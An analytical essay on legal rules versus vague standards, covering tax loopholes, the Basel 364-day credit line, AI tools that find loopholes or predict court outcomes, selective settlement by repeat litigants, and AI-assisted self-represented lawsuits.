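The saving used in this calculation should be the amount the taxpayer expects to keep. If a plan has an even chance of failing on audit, its expected value halves, even before penalties. In the example, each candidate would then be worth $5,000, and only the search with a filter would be worth its cost. But an adviser can sell one plan to many clients. With 20 clients who each save $10 million, a candidate is worth $200,000 to the group, and even the human team is worth its cost. This helps explain why big accounting firms developed such plans long before AI. PwC kept the one described above in an internal "Ideasource database".

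### How rare transactions become common

Kaplow's advice to write detailed rules only for frequent conduct assumes that lawmakers can estimate how frequent the conduct will be before they choose between a rule and a standard. David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that avoidance undermines this assumption, because people move towards any transaction that the rules tax too lightly. A transaction that was rare when Congress wrote the rule can become common because of the rule.

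Suppose a simple rule undertaxes an odd kind of lease by $100,000, and 20 companies a year sign such leases for ordinary business reasons. The government loses $2 million a year, which may be less than the cost of writing a special clause and making every other company read it. On Kaplow's reasoning, lawmakers should probably leave the rule unchanged. Then advisers notice the gap, and 2,000 companies a year sign such leases. The loss is now $200 million a year, and many of those companies have leases that suit their business less well than the ones they would otherwise have chosen.

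Lawmakers who rely only on rules would therefore need detailed clauses for many transactions that hardly anyone yet uses. Weisbach proposes keeping the rules simple and backing them with a standard against abuse. Companies then have less reason to adopt the odd lease, so it stays rare and lawmakers can safely leave it out of the rules. This depends on courts applying the standard well enough to deter people. It also matters how easily others can copy a transaction. For example, the lease would spread slowly if it tied companies to equipment they did not want.

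### The 364-day credit line

The 1988 Basel accord on bank capital produced an unusually well-measured case of a precise rule being exploited. A credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to a certain amount whenever the borrower asks, and the borrower pays a fee on the unused part. The accord counted half of the unused amount as a loan if the line ran for more than a year, and none of it otherwise. A bank holding capital worth 8 per cent of its loans therefore needed $4 million for an unused two-year line of $100 million to an ordinary company, and nothing for a 364-day one.

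Plosser and Santos (2018), in *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital*, studied how the price of these lines changed in the United States, where regulators phased in the accord from 1991 and applied it fully from 1993. Their sample contains only 36 lines labelled as 364-day facilities from before the accord, but such lines soon became widespread as companies moved to them from longer lines. About 17 per cent of borrowers who previously had two-year lines took a one-year line after the accord, nearly as many as took another two-year line.

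Banks cut prices to bring this about. Compared with longer lines, the fee on the unused part of short lines fell by about 0.03 percentage points, and the interest margin on money borrowed fell by about 0.44 points. Over a shorter period around the change, the fee fell by 0.05 points and the margin by 0.18. The second pair is probably the better guide, because the first covers 17 years, when other events might have affected prices. Plosser and Santos found no similar fall when they compared lines of one to two years with lines of three to four years, all of which received the same capital treatment. Ordinary short-term loans did not become cheaper relative to longer ones either. Both checks suggest that the capital rule caused the change, rather than a general fall in the price of short-term credit.

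The original accord deliberately favoured short-term promises to lend, so a bank offering a genuine one-year line was doing what the rule allowed. Some banks went further. American Banker's *Popular corporate credit lines pose risks for banks and borrowers* describes 364-day lines that borrowers could extend for up to three years, though banks and the Federal Reserve still treated them as short-term. These lines gave borrowers most of what a three-year line offers while avoiding the capital charge, which fits the definition of a loophole well.

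Plosser and Santos use the lower fees to estimate that avoidance cost banks as much as five cents of income for each dollar of capital saved. That estimate assumes a borrower whose loans count at half weight. At full weight, which their paper describes as usual for companies, the capital saved doubles and the cost falls to about two and a half cents per dollar. Both figures may be too low, because banks that had already moved all the willing borrowers had no reason to cut fees further. The journal version of *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital* (Plosser and Santos, 2024) reports that banks with less capital responded more strongly, presumably because they had the most to gain.

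Kisin and Manela (2016), in *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, use a loophole to estimate how much capital requirements cost banks. Before the 2008 crisis, the largest banks relaxed their requirements by giving guarantees to separate entities that held assets and financed them with short-term debt. A bank that pays to use a loophole reveals roughly how much complying with the rule would cost it. Plosser and Santos doubt the estimates, which depend on the assumption that banks could move almost any asset into such an entity and finance it cheaply.

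In both cases, most of the expense came from using the loophole rather than finding it. Banks hardly needed to search for the 364-day line, but they had to persuade borrowers to accept it. AI may make loopholes much cheaper to find without making them cheaper to use, so the number of loopholes a machine finds could greatly overstate the money at risk.

### Closing gaps

Governments respond to a loophole by amending the rule, and the faster they do so, the less the loophole is worth. Suppose the $10 million plan saves money evenly over two years. If the authority closes the gap after three months, the plan saves only $1.25 million, and a candidate plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working is worth $1,250. Searching would no longer pay if an expert had to check every candidate, but it would still pay with the filter at $460.

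In practice, amendments usually take much longer than three months. A tax authority that relies on returns may first see a strategy years after people began to use it. Basel regulators finished revising the treatment of short credit lines in 2004, eleven years after the original accord took full effect in the United States. Under its standard method, the new accord, Basel II, generally counted 20 per cent of the unused amount on short lines, but still counted nothing if the bank could cancel the line at any time without notice. The use of 364-day lines declined sharply from about 2004, although American regulators did not approve their final rules until late 2007. Fees and margins on short lines rose again, though margins may have risen partly because short-term loans also became more expensive at that time.

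Basel II left an advantage for short credit lines, since longer ones still counted at 50 per cent. The final Basel 3 standards, which the EU, the UK and the US are each putting into their own rules, count both at 40 per cent, according to Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026). Cutting a line from 366 days to 364 will then save no capital under the standard method. Removing the one-year threshold closes this gap more securely than moving it to two years would have. Lines that the bank can cancel unconditionally will count at 10 per cent, up from zero, so banks will still have some reason to write contracts that qualify.

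Legislatures often prefer to close a loophole by adding a narrow clause. Brennan and Schizer call this a "Band-Aid" that denies favourable treatment to some transactions while preserving it for others, and find that such clauses are often "ineffective or even counterproductive". A clause aimed at one contract gives investors a reason to look for a similar contract that it doesn't cover. Many patches in the simulations by Liu and colleagues failed in the same way.

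Each new clause can also interact with everything already in the code. Adding one provision to 10,000 creates 10,000 new pairs and about 50 million new triples. Almost all of them will be harmless, but a legislature that passes hundreds of narrow clauses creates many more combinations in which to search for loopholes. A clause may also need further guidance before it works. Dalezman and Lenertz's *When the IRS Prefers Not to* examines three related provisions on derivatives, including section 1260. It concludes that where a statute requires the IRS to write regulations, softer measures, such as adding a transaction to the list of those taxpayers must report, slow the development of the law. If a legislature is willing to let a regulator amend its own rules, the regulator will usually act faster than the legislature.

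### Testing drafts

Governments could also search for gaps before a law takes effect. In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed a program for this called Shelter Check. Congressional staff would run a tax bill through it before a vote, the IRS would test draft regulations and rulings, and judges' clerks would test draft opinions. The idea came partly from *Peracchi*, a 1998 case in which an appeals court ended its opinion with two paragraphs on whether it had accidentally approved a tax shelter, but covered only a few scenarios.

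Testing a draft for loopholes is much easier than searching the whole law for them. Suppose tax law consists of 100,000 authorities (statutes, rulings and cases), and every scheme uses two of them. Adding a draft authority creates 100,000 new pairs to check, while the existing law already contains 4,999,950,000. If schemes use three authorities, testing the draft is still easier than searching the whole law, but it means checking about 5 billion new combinations.

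Blair-Stanek and colleagues argue that if Shelter Check had existed in 1974, the IRS would have learned that taxpayers could combine its ruling with section 956. It could have withdrawn the ruling or limited it to exchanges in which the company paid only with its own shares. In 1997, Congress could have barred Roth accounts from owning export companies. The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, since they already knew which combinations mattered. A program running in 1974 would have had to pick out the right one among many false alarms.

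Human lawyers would review whatever the program flagged. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think the program should tolerate false alarms to miss fewer real schemes, because tax lawyers are good at judging whether a plan is plausible but bad at foreseeing how people might misuse a provision. False alarms are less of a problem for drafters than for taxpayers. A taxpayer needs to know whether a court would accept a doubtful plan, but a drafter can often add a sentence to exclude it without settling that question. Adding a sentence for every alarm, however, would soon make the bill long and complicated.

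When Blair-Stanek and colleagues made the proposal, they wrote that the necessary AI did not exist unless some firm had developed it in secret. Their later experiments show that models can now do part of the work. Sadler and Sherburn ran the closest test of reviewing drafts, and their results were less encouraging, although newer models may do better. Liu and colleagues also suggest testing rules before they take effect and say that experts must verify whatever the models propose.

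A government that checks only new drafts for loopholes leaves others to search the existing law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggest that the IRS or academics also search the existing law and report what they find, as security researchers report software flaws. They expect that advisers working for rich clients could more easily afford the computing power. Advisers also need only one plan that works, while the government would have to find most of the plans that work.

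### The case for keeping rules

The risk of exploitation does not mean that lawmakers should abandon precise rules. If they replaced a list of banned solvents with a broad prohibition to catch the few firms that exploit gaps in the list, every dry cleaner would lose clear notice of which solvents are banned.

Rules also help ensure equal treatment. Under a rule, two companies with the same facts should owe the same tax whichever official handles the file, and either can point to the text if an official treats it worse. Loopholes weaken this advantage because a company with a clever adviser can rearrange its affairs and pay less than a competitor. But the competitor can usually copy the arrangement once it becomes known, and cheaper advice would make copying easier.

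The most practical advantage of precise rules is that people can see a gap and repair it for everyone at once. When the IRS revoked the 1974 ruling, no other company could rely on it for a new plan. An official's mistake in one case under a vague standard may leave no trace beyond that file. Credit lines that stopped a day short of the threshold were easy to spot, and economists could count them in a commercial loan database. Regulators still took more than a decade to respond, which suggests that they also need time and political will to act on what they see.

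## How vague standards deter, and what prediction changes

A vague standard has no exact threshold that people can stay just short of. It deters people mainly because they do not know how a court will apply it. Posner notes in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* that they would have to study past cases to predict what the court would do. People who will not pay for that research tend to avoid anything a court might find unlawful, so software that made such predictions cheaply might change their behaviour even if the law stayed the same.

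### An example with 100 schemes

Suppose a tax statute disallows "abusive" arrangements, and 100 different schemes would each save a company $10 million. Courts would certainly reject 75 of them, and would reject each of the other 25 with a probability of 0.4. The tax authority detects nine schemes in ten. A company that loses in court repays the tax plus a penalty of 40 per cent of it. The expected cost of a scheme, as a multiple of the tax saved, is

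*d* × *q* × (1 + *f*)

where *d* is the probability of detection, *q* is the probability that the court rejects the scheme, and *f* is the penalty rate.

Two companies face the same statute, courts and penalty. The first cannot tell the schemes apart, so it faces an average *q* of 0.85. Its expected cost is 0.9 × 0.85 × 1.4, or 1.07 times the saving, so it uses none of them. The second can pick out the 25 better schemes, which have a *q* of 0.4 and an expected cost of 0.50 times the saving. It expects to keep about $5 million from each, or $124 million altogether.

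Even imperfect prediction can benefit a company. The table shows the results when a company correctly sorts a given share of the schemes in each group and then uses every scheme it judges to be one of the better ones.

| Share sorted correctly | Schemes picked | Certain losers among them | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting, uses all | 100 | 75 | −$71 million |
| 60 per cent | 45 | 30 | −$4 million |
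| 80 per cent | 35 | 15 | $60 million |
| 100 per cent | 25 | 0 | $124 million |

The company breaks even at about 61 per cent. Overall accuracy can mislead here, because a program that rejected every scheme would sort 75 of the 100 correctly but be useless to the company. A forecast is worth paying for only if it can identify schemes among the other 25.

The government could raise the penalty, but deterring the company that can sort the schemes would take a rate of 178 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the company that cannot. The example leaves out legal fees, reputation and dislike of risk, which would make both companies more cautious.

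### Too much caution or too little

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that uncertainty about a legal limit can lead a company to comply too much or too little. In their model, a company chooses how much of a harmful activity to do, such as emitting pollution. At the best level for society, the company's profit from the last unit equals the harm that unit does to everyone else. A court later decides what the limit was, and a company above it pays for all the harm it did. If everyone knows the limit in advance and it is set at the best level, the company stops there.

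Suppose that a factory is at the best level, but its owner does not know where the court will set the limit. The factory's emissions do $1 million of harm, and the owner expects an even chance of being held liable. Cutting one more tonne would cost $10,000 in profit and prevent $10,000 of harm. The cut saves $5,000 in expected damages, because the owner has only an even chance of paying for that tonne's harm. It also makes liability for the whole $1 million less likely. If the cut lowers the chance of liability by one percentage point, it saves another $10,000, for a total of $15,000, and the factory cuts more than it should. If the chance falls by only 0.2 points, the total saving is $7,000, and the factory has reason to emit more.

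In general, the factory is too cautious when

*g* × *H* > (1 − *F*) × *h*

where *F* is the chance of liability, *g* is how much one more tonne raises that chance, *H* is the total harm and *h* is the harm done by the last tonne. When the inequality is reversed, the factory does too much harm. The two effects need not cancel out, even if the court is equally likely to set the limit too high or too low.

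The result also depends on what a company pays when it loses. If the factory paid only for the harm above the limit, a narrow loss would cost it almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell find that the factory would always comply too little. Tax often works in a similar way. If a company values a donated painting at $12 million and a court later values it at $10 million, the company loses only the extra deduction and pays a penalty on the tax that deduction saved. With a 40 per cent penalty, the company gains on average by raising the valuation as long as the chance of being caught and losing is below about 71 per cent.

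Good predictions would remove these distortions because the company would know where the limit is. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on legal uncertainty, likewise argues that lower uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions and greater private gains, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. Both effects are plausible. When courts draw the line in the right place, a company that can see the line has little reason to cross it. In the example with 100 schemes, the company profits because it can predict which 25 schemes courts would often uphold even though they defeat the statute's purpose. The damage from prediction therefore depends on how often courts make predictable mistakes.

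### How well software predicts courts

Researchers have studied prediction most closely at the US Supreme Court, which publishes a great deal of material about a few judges. In 2002, a simple statistical model correctly predicted 75 per cent of that term's cases, compared with 59 per cent for human forecasters. In 2017, Daniel Katz and colleagues published a model that correctly predicted 70 per cent of case outcomes and 72 per cent of individual votes in cases from 1816 to 2015. It used structured data about each case, such as the legal issue, and did not take the parties' arguments as input.

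Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on court filings, oral arguments and votes from the 2010 to 2023 terms, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. It predicted 82 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 76 per cent for participants in a public forecasting contest. But the Court usually takes a case to reverse the decision below, so always guessing "reverse" would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The term had fewer than sixty cases, so the model got only about five more right than that guess would have.

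A taxpayer might care more about the model's confidence than its average accuracy, because it can choose to use only the schemes with confident forecasts. When Stiglitz's model gave an outcome a probability of at least 75 per cent, it was right every time, although there must have been few such cases. However, the model relied on oral argument, which improved its predictions substantially. A taxpayer deciding whether to use a scheme has no oral argument because there is no case yet.

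Results also vary from year to year. According to the Civitas Institute, an American policy institute, contestants correctly predicted 94.74 per cent of the cases in the term that began in October 2025, far more than in the previous term. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5 and three other general-purpose models on the argued cases of the same term. They concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their success in predicting votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. The models did badly on politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds, and tax disputes are also often technical.

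There is less evidence that software can predict other courts. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the facts of 22 free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model got 82 per cent right without special guidance and 77 per cent when told how the court reasons. Always guessing that the state had violated the applicant's rights would also have scored 77 per cent, so the model's best result beat that guess by one case. The model also had an advantage that no litigant has, because the court wrote the summary of the facts after hearing both sides.

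Such summaries can reveal the result. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their best models scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. Doctoral students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 on the same short summaries. A model given only 200 revealing phrases, such as "claimant failed to", still scored 0.56.

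When Watson and colleagues removed those phrases and retrained the model, its score hardly fell. They take this as a sign that the summaries also contain real information about who will win. That is probably right, but other clues may well have remained, because an AI system chose the phrases and a law professor who checked a sample agreed with it only 53 per cent of the time.

Older general-purpose models could hardly predict court decisions on some tests. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), three leading models of 2024 agreed with the court between 46 and 54 per cent of the time on questions with two possible winners. They agreed with each other more often than with the court, so if many companies relied on similar models, they might all make the same mistakes. *ALARB* (2025), a test built from Arabic-language cases, gave models the court's own reasoning, yet fewer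 than half of them stated the correct verdict more than 60 per cent of the time.

None of these studies focuses on tax, so they cannot show whether a company could reach the 61 per cent needed in the example. They suggest that software can sometimes beat a simple guess, but usually by a modest margin and with information a taxpayer would not have when planning a scheme.

In 2016, Benjamin Alarie, a tax scholar at the University of Toronto, predicted a "legal singularity", in which better data and software would make the law practically complete. People might still disagree about the facts, but once they settled them, everyone would know the legal result. Alarie also co-founded a company that sells legal prediction software.

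Critics doubt that past judgments contain the information such a system would need. According to Watson and colleagues, Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell argued in 2018 that models may learn how judges justify a decision afterwards rather than what led to it. Stiglitz worries that even if prediction works, parties would settle cases that looked hopeless under current law, including some that would have given courts the chance to change it.

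If Alarie were right, every standard would become a rule in Kaplow's sense, but no legislature would have written or approved the details. They would follow from past court decisions, including mistaken ones.

### Where past cases mislead

It is hard to predict how a court will treat a new scheme because no court has decided a case like it. Stiglitz warns that his model may be unreliable on rare subjects, such as the law on Native American tribes, where it had few examples to learn from. It may also become less reliable as judges retire or issues become politically controversial. A scheme that combines two provisions for the first time is an extreme case of a rare subject. The researchers found no court decision matching the straddle plan that o1-preview invented. A model could compare the plan with earlier straddles, but the first judge to see it might care more that nobody had suffered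 the loss being claimed.

Models can also misjudge which legal texts still matter. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested models on how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another, and found that the models relied too readily on misleading legal sources and that larger models did so more. This is a serious weakness in a model that gives tax advice, since a ruling the authority has withdrawn may look like strong support for a scheme.

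The cases that reach a judge are also an unusual sample of disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle when one side is clearly going to win, so the disputes left for trial are close to even. Stiglitz found some support for this at the Supreme Court, where his model predicted few certain losers, although the justices' choice of cases also affects the pattern. If easy cases settle, software might predict ordinary disputes better than the published results suggest.

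In tax, however, the selection of cases for court could make predictions too pessimistic for taxpayers. Suppose the authority finds 100 schemes, takes the 30 weakest to court and wins 27 of those cases. It settles the other 70 on generous terms. A model trained on the judgments would predict that taxpayers lose 90 per cent of the time, and its data would leave out the settlements and the schemes that the authority never found. An adviser with many clients might know about both, and could combine that private knowledge with the public record.

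Judges can also change their approach once they see how companies are using their decisions. The 25 better schemes might all depend on the same legal question, so that one ruling decides them all. The company would then have a 60 per cent chance of winning everywhere and saving $250 million, and a 40 per cent chance of losing everywhere, at an expected net cost of $65 million. The expected gain is still $124 million, but the company can no longer rely on wins in some cases to pay for losses in others. A legislature could also close the gap, in some countries even for past transactions.

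Judges may not notice a scheme in time, because a judge usually sees one scheme at a time, while the company may have studied hundreds of the judge's earlier decisions. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) makes the related point that far more public data exists about Supreme Court justices than about the advocates who appear before them. Stiglitz suggests that courts could limit prediction by controlling the information they release, for example by waiting longer to announce which judges will hear a case or by changing how they attribute opinions to individual judges. This would also make the law harder to predict for people who only want to obey it.

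### Keeping the law uncertain on purpose

Some governments may prefer to keep a standard vague. In the example, uncertainty stopped a company from using any of the 100 schemes, although the penalty alone was too low to deter the 25 better ones. The authority did not need to identify those schemes or write a clause against each. *Probabilistic Compliance* suggests that when legal advice reduces compliance, a regulator can either clarify the law or repeat that it remains ambiguous.

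Honest companies also pay for this uncertainty. Suppose a company claims $10 million of relief that the legislature meant it to have, but a court has a 20 per cent chance of mistaking its arrangement for an abusive one. If the authority is as likely to challenge this claim as any scheme, at 90 per cent, and a company that loses must repay the relief plus a 40 per cent penalty, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.4 × $10 million, or about $2.5 million. A penalty of 178 per cent, high enough to deter a company that can predict the courts, would raise the honest company's expected cost to about $5 million, and some companies would give up the relief.

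Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain why a cautious company cannot avoid the burden of legal uncertainty by adjusting its behaviour. When the law becomes less certain, the company is more likely to fall short of what a regulator wants, and also more likely to exceed it by a wide margin. It is penalised for falling short but gets no reward for exceeding the requirement. They argue that this is why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer law and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear.

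The burden Baker and Raskolnikov identify arises when authorities are more likely to pursue larger departures from the law, which Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why* describes as a common tendency among regulators. Authorities are unlikely to give up this practice because it is a sensible way to use a limited staff. Baker and Raskolnikov therefore recommend making the law clearer and enforcement less prone to error.

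Deliberately vague standards are harder to justify when some companies can predict how courts will rule. Those companies keep their best schemes, and the burden falls on the others, which give up legitimate transactions or pay for a margin of safety. Vagueness may still be worthwhile where few companies can predict rulings well, or where a mistake by the regulated party would be very harmful. In tax, the companies that stand to gain most from good forecasts are also the ones it is most important to deter.

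Companies also have a chance to influence a standard while its content is still undecided. Kotowski and colleagues, who modeled how a large bank could sway a capital standard, mention the Volcker Rule, which limits American banks' trading on their own account. Banks that expect such a ban will avoid some activities in advance, which makes the regulator more likely to ban those activities. By the same reasoning, a large bank that wants to keep an activity has reason to continue it while the regulator is deciding, so that a ban looks expensive.

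## Whether vague standards favour the richest party

A company can also influence a standard after the legislature has enacted it, by choosing which disputes reach a judge. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, explained why only some litigants can do this. He distinguished "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies, who fight many similar cases. Galanter's ideal repeat player expects to litigate again, has little at stake in any one case, and has the resources to plan for the long run.

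### Choosing which cases reach judgment

A one-shotter wants compensation or custody of a child, and has no later case in which a good precedent would help. A repeat player will face the same legal question again, so it cares how the court answers. Galanter therefore expected repeat players to settle cases likely to produce a bad precedent, and to fight or appeal those likely to produce a good one. The one-shotter usually has no reason to refuse a generous settlement.

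His main example comes from Stewart Macaulay's study of American car makers and their dealers. The Good Faith Act let dealers sue a manufacturer for treating them in bad faith. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide its future conduct. According to Macaulay, manufacturers settled when the facts favoured the dealer and fought when they didn't, which produced a series of decisions that favoured the manufacturers.

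Suppose ten dealers each sue one manufacturer for $100,000. If all ten cases went to judgment, the manufacturer would win five and lose five, and the published record would include all ten results. Instead, the manufacturer settles the five weak cases for $100,000 each and wins the rest. It pays $500,000 either way, but the published record now contains only its five wins.

A later dealer whose claim is as strong as the settled ones will find that no dealer has ever won. If this discourages 50 such dealers and they accept $20,000 each, the manufacturer saves $4 million. It could therefore have paid the first five dealers much more than their claims were worth and still saved money overall.

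This depends on the settlements staying private. Galanter noted that where claimants' lawyers share information, as he had heard they did in car accident cases, a settlement can work rather like a precedent. He also pointed out that few lawsuits are decided by questions about what the law is, and that large organisations don't always follow their own long-run interests. An insurance company may fight a big claim it ought to settle, because approving the payment would put an employee's career at risk.

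### How decisions turn into sub-rules

Selective settlement matters more under a standard than under a rule because binding decisions gradually turn parts of a standard into rules, a process lawyers call "rulification". The ruling on unheated apartments did this to the word "habitable". *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) illustrates the process with a theme park sign with the words "must be mature enough to ride". One judge turns away a twelve-year-old, another admits an otherwise similar thirteen-year-old, and a third decides that anyone caught jumping the queue is too immature.

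Coenen writes mainly about the relationship between higher and lower courts, but his account also shows what a party can gain by controlling which cases courts decide. Suppose the manufacturer warned all ten dealers in writing about poor sales before it cancelled their contracts. Sales really were poor in the five cases it fought. In the five it settled, the warning was a pretext to get rid of dealers who had refused to take unwanted cars. A judge who sees only the first group may write that a written warning and time to improve are enough to show good faith.

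The manufacturer can then send a warning to every dealer it might want to drop, and software could draft the warnings for almost nothing. A judge who had seen one of the pretexts would probably have required the warning to be honest. By settling the cases that involved pretexts, the manufacturer has obtained a sub-rule it can satisfy with paperwork.

Such a sub-rule may be hard to remove. Coenen writes that a lower court can easily make a higher court's standard more specific, but needs a much stronger justification to loosen a higher court's rule. If an appeal court adopts the manufacturer's sub-rule, the trial courts below it can add details but can't readily return to a general inquiry into good faith.

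Higher courts sometimes try to prevent this. Florida's supreme court had listed the training and performance records that police needed before they could rely on a drug-sniffing dog. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected the checklist and told judges to consider all the circumstances. Coenen calls such an instruction a "rule against rulification" and thinks it can slow the process but not stop it, since each decision still gives some guidance. If a judge admits a girl to the ride only because she is a teenager, every other teenager has a strong claim to ride, but a decision that relies on her age, size, behaviour and experience together helps few other children. Decisions of the second kind would make the manufacturer's five wins less useful to it, but would also give honest manufacturers and dealers less guidance.

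### What win rates can show

It is hard to measure how much repeat players gain from such tactics, because the tactics determine which cases researchers can see. Galanter cited figures for the US government, whose appeals to the Supreme Court need the Solicitor General's approval. The Solicitor General approved an appeal in only a tenth of the defeats that the government could have appealed, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. With this careful selection, the government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought, only a few points more than the roughly two-thirds that appellants in general won.

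The government had a larger advantage when its opponents appealed. It won 56 per cent of those cases in 1964–66, whereas parties defending an appeal generally won about a third. Robert Scigliano, who compiled the figures, credited the office's expertise, its good standing with the justices and its agreement with their legal views. The opponents may also have brought weaker appeals, since they were much less selective, and a win rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

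Win rates in lower courts are also hard to interpret. Galanter cited a study of 7,900 civil cases in three American cities, which found that businesses and government bodies won more often than individual plaintiffs. But a lender who sues over an unpaid loan usually has a signed contract and a simple case, so a high win rate may reflect merit. In 1999, 25 years after Galanter's article, one commentator still thought nobody had shown that repeat play was important in litigation.

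Wealth and repeat play also need not go together. Epp's *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* summarises Galanter's theory as a claim that parties with more resources do better because they are more likely to be repeat players. Galanter noted exceptions, such as a wealthy defendant in a criminal trial, who may never have been in court before.

In *Ruling for the Rich*, Prat, Scott Morton and Spitz (2026) studied wealth more directly, using 1,782 US Supreme Court cases from 1953 to 2022. They counted a vote as "pro-rich" if the outcome it supported would directly shift resources to the party more likely to be wealthy. In the 1950s, justices appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents sided with the wealthier party about equally often, in roughly 40 to 45 per cent of cases. By 2022, the estimated gap between the two groups was 47 percentage points. Quartz reports that Republican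 appointees were by then voting for the wealthier party 70 per cent of the time.

Justices who sit together hear the same cases and read the same briefs, so better lawyers and selective settlement can't explain that gap. The gap shows that the result can depend heavily on who is judging. The study doesn't establish which votes were legally correct or test Galanter's theory, but it suggests another advantage for a party with many cases. Such a party can delay a dispute or choose another court until it finds judges likely to agree with it, while a one-shotter usually has to take the judge she gets.

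The effect of being unable to afford a lawyer is also difficult to measure. The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a finding that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 per cent of their cases in US federal district courts from 1998 to 2017. Some of them probably had no lawyer because their claims were weak. But *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) cites experimental evidence that legal assistance materially improves results, so weak claims are unlikely to be the only reason these plaintiffs lost so often.

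### Lobbying and government litigants

Replacing standards with rules would not remove the influence of wealthy parties, because they can also lobby the people who write the rules. Galanter lists lobbying among the advantages of repeat players, whose experience makes them more persuasive. He cites an account of parking regulations near a pier that came to favour the shipping company and the longshoremen, who were always there, over people who visited once. But lobbying at least produces a published rule that opponents can read and criticise, while a company need not tell anyone which cases it is settling or why.

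A new standard also has no known line for wealthy parties to approach, as banks approached the one-year threshold with 364-day credit lines. This protection weakens as courts decide cases, and it weakens fastest against the parties with the most information. In the example, the manufacturer knows the facts of all ten disputes, while a dealer's lawyer can read about only five.

The argument about selective settlement is weakest in tax, where the authority is a repeat player too. Suppose a ruling against a scheme would cost one company $20 million in later years. The company would pay up to $20 million extra to settle and avoid the ruling, but the ruling would bring the authority the same $20 million, so the authority has no reason to accept less. If 50 such companies use the scheme, the ruling is worth $1 billion to the authority, far more than any one of them would pay to prevent it.

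This assumes that the authority thinks as far ahead as the company, has enough staff to fight, and can settle cases it expects to lose. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead*, a later reassessment of Galanter's argument, points out that governments may find prominent cases hard to settle because of the bad publicity. An authority may therefore take a weak case to court and create a precedent that favours taxpayers. In disputes between private parties, such as dealers and manufacturers, there may be no public body with an interest in correcting one-sided precedents. A trade union can do this for workers, so Galanter classed lawsuits between unions and companies as contests between repeat players.

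### Cheap legal help for occasional litigants

AI could make it cheaper for occasional litigants to bring the cases missing from the record. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model a person who can hire a lawyer, represent herself or give up. She represents herself when

*e* / *s* ≤ *v* ≤ (*p* − *e*) / (*w* − *s*)

where *v* is the value of her claim, *e* is the cost of her own effort, *p* is the lawyer's fee, and *s* and *w* are her chances of winning alone and with a lawyer.

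Suppose a person can hire a lawyer for $20,000 and win half the time, or represent herself with $5,000 worth of effort and win one time in ten. Nobody would go to court alone, because people with claims above $40,000 would hire a lawyer and people with smaller claims would give up. If AI reduces the effort to $1,000, people with claims between $10,000 and $47,500 represent themselves. Most of them would otherwise have given up, but those with claims between $40,000 and $47,500 would have hired a lawyer, and their chance of winning falls from a half to a tenth.

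Recent figures from US federal courts fit the prediction that more people would sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that, excluding prisoners' cases, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party rose to 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025, after two decades near 11 per cent. The increase was concentrated in cases such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. There was almost no increase in patent and securities fraud cases. The number of cases brought by lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new litigants would not otherwise have sued.

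Researchers disagree about how much of the increase AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI is driving it. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt and notes that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The recent growth is much faster, at 52 per cent in two years, from 27,370 cases in fiscal 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts and estimated a relative increase of 6.6 percentage points. That makes a general rise in litigation a less likely explanation, but prisoners differ from other litigants in many ways. Shah and Levy accept that their evidence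 is descriptive, since everyone gained access to the tools at the same time.

The new litigants don't seem to win more often. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that clear wins stayed below 1 per cent and judges dismissed about 63 per cent, up from 60 per cent. Settlements rose from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter, so more people probably got something. But settlements set no precedent, so they don't change how courts read the standard.

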